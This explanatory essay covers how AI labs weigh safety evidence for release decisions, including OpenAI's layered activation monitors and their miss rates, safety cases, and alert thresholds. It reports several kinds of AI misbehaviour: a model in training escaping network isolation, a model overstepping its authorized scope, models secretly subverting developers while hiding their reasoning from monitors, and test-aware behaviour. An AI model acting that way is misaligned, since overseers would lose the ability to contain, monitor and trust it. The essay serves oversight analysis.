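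Some of OpenAI's rules are much more definite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

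Under this rule, the developer has to show that the work is safe, so an unexplained alarm stops it, just as an unexplained failure would count against a drug under the FDA's approach. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses. Investigators also see only what the detectors pass on, a weakness common to all filters in series. If each stage catches 95 percent of the real breaches that reach it, the two together catch about 90 percent.

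OpenAI handled its Astra model similarly. In August it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical, the higher of the framework's two levels for hacking, but it applied its strictest security anyway. Many tests and training jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. That explanation leaves out how often the model overstepped, how many trials OpenAI ran, and whether it had set a limit beforehand. The decision was cautious whichever method OpenAI used, but outsiders cannot tell whether a slightly better result would have led to a release.

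### Arguments instead of scores

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes a more structured way to combine evidence, with safety documentation required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case of the kind used in the nuclear and aviation industries, which is a written argument that supports specific claims about risk with evidence. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected behavior at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as those industries are about their systems.

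An outside review of OpenAI gives an idea of what such claims look like. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the testing organization Apollo Research will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

- training gave the models no incentive to do so;
- strong tests do not provoke it;
- the models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
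- the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Averaging the four scores would be useless here, because the claims play different parts in the argument. The first three are reasons to believe that the model won't attempt subversion, and the fourth covers the case where it does. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of making an attempt, and monitoring has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected attempt is 1 percent. But a model that works against its developers has a reason to hide its thinking, so the two failures may well occur together, and the true figure could be close to 10 percent.

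OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different safeguards for three stages. During research, OpenAI mainly confines the model to isolated computing environments. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behavior closely. After public release, it adds protections against large-scale misuse and misbehavior.

A good result at one stage doesn't make up for a failure at another. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, a model in training got around its network isolation on September 20 through a configuration flaw, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A good alignment score would not have justified ignoring that escape. The report adds that the new safety-case process slows releases.

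OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for bad behavior. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the post, explains their limits. Fixed tests can show whether a known problem has returned, but they cover only known risks and selected situations, and a model may recognize them. Audits can find failures that ordinary use would not reveal, but their results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and they don't show how often a failure occurs in practice.

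Suppose the fixed tests find no failures in 3,000 prompts, monitoring finds 20 in a million conversations, and an auditor discovers a way to make the model fail half the time. The average of 0, 0.002 and 50 percent would be meaningless. Monitoring measures how often users currently encounter failures, provided it catches most of them, and the audit shows what a determined person could achieve. A developer then has to judge how likely people are to find the auditor's method and how bad the result would be. OpenAI is right that the three together are more convincing than any one alone, but developers still have to decide what to do when they conflict.

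Awareness of being tested complicates the comparison further, and a developer can't correct for it by assuming that it makes every test result too favorable. In an OpenAI study reported by РБК-Україна, models with higher scores for "metagaming", a tendency to reason about the test itself, heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

### Buffers and safety margins

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. The company also sets lower alert thresholds so it can tell when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking. Google sped up its work on protections, although it judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

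Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80 percent. If scores could rise by 15 points before the next tests, and a measurement could be 5 points too low, the alert threshold should be 60 percent. Developers can estimate the measurement error statistically, but they have to forecast the rise in scores. Anthropic had trouble making such forecasts under an early version of its policy, which required a buffer large enough for a sixfold scale-up. In 2024 it reported that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, and that it had used observations and rough estimates instead.

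Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should also set a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty. The sources of uncertainty they should consider include tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, capabilities that improve after the assessment, and doubts about how well the protections work. Companies must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, using numbers, words or both.

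The Code prescribes no confidence level and no rule for combining tests. A company could satisfy it with an upper confidence bound or with a well-argued judgment. This flexibility is sensible while methods are changing quickly, but two companies could follow the Code with very different margins.

### Judgment against formula

A fixed rule is most valuable when a company badly wants a particular answer. Executives who have announced a launch date will more readily believe that a bad result was a fluke. If they wrote down the limit, the summary statistic and the number of attempts beforehand, they must either follow the rule or break it openly. Outsiders can check the calculation, and competitors can adopt the same standard, so a cautious company is less likely to fall behind.

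OpenAI has made the last of these arguments itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to share capability limits and to show that they have adequate protections before a model goes beyond one. They would base the limits on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

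perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity would make a weak limit by itself. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one is far better at planning a cyberattack. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but nobody outside the company can verify them because it calculated them with internal code. A company under pressure to pass a fixed limit would also have a strong reason to improve its model in ways that the measurement misses.

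The case for judgment is strongest when the important evidence is something nobody planned to measure. The testers who felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update had noticed a problem that OpenAI had no release test for. Anthropic could raise its risk rating after incidents without first deciding how many points an incident was worth. Experts can also recognize that a test has become too easy or that a high score came from a loophole, while a formula would still use those scores as usual.

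But the people making the judgment usually gain from a release, and their judgment is hard to prove wrong. If a company calls a risk low and nothing happens, the rating could still have been wrong. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if the results had been somewhat worse.

It makes sense to let either a fixed rule or a panel of experts stop a release. If each misses 20 percent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get past both. The real gain would be smaller, because the experts look at many of the same test results that the rule uses. There would also be more false alarms, as with any added test.

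A company will sometimes have good reason to set aside a failed test, such as having found and fixed a fault in the judge. It should then publish the original result, the reason and the outcome of the repeated test, so that readers can tell whether the exception was justified.

According to thezvi, OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce, an outside assessor, examine the quality and coverage of its alignment tests. The first review doesn't cover how OpenAI uses the results, but the two organizations plan a second review in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.
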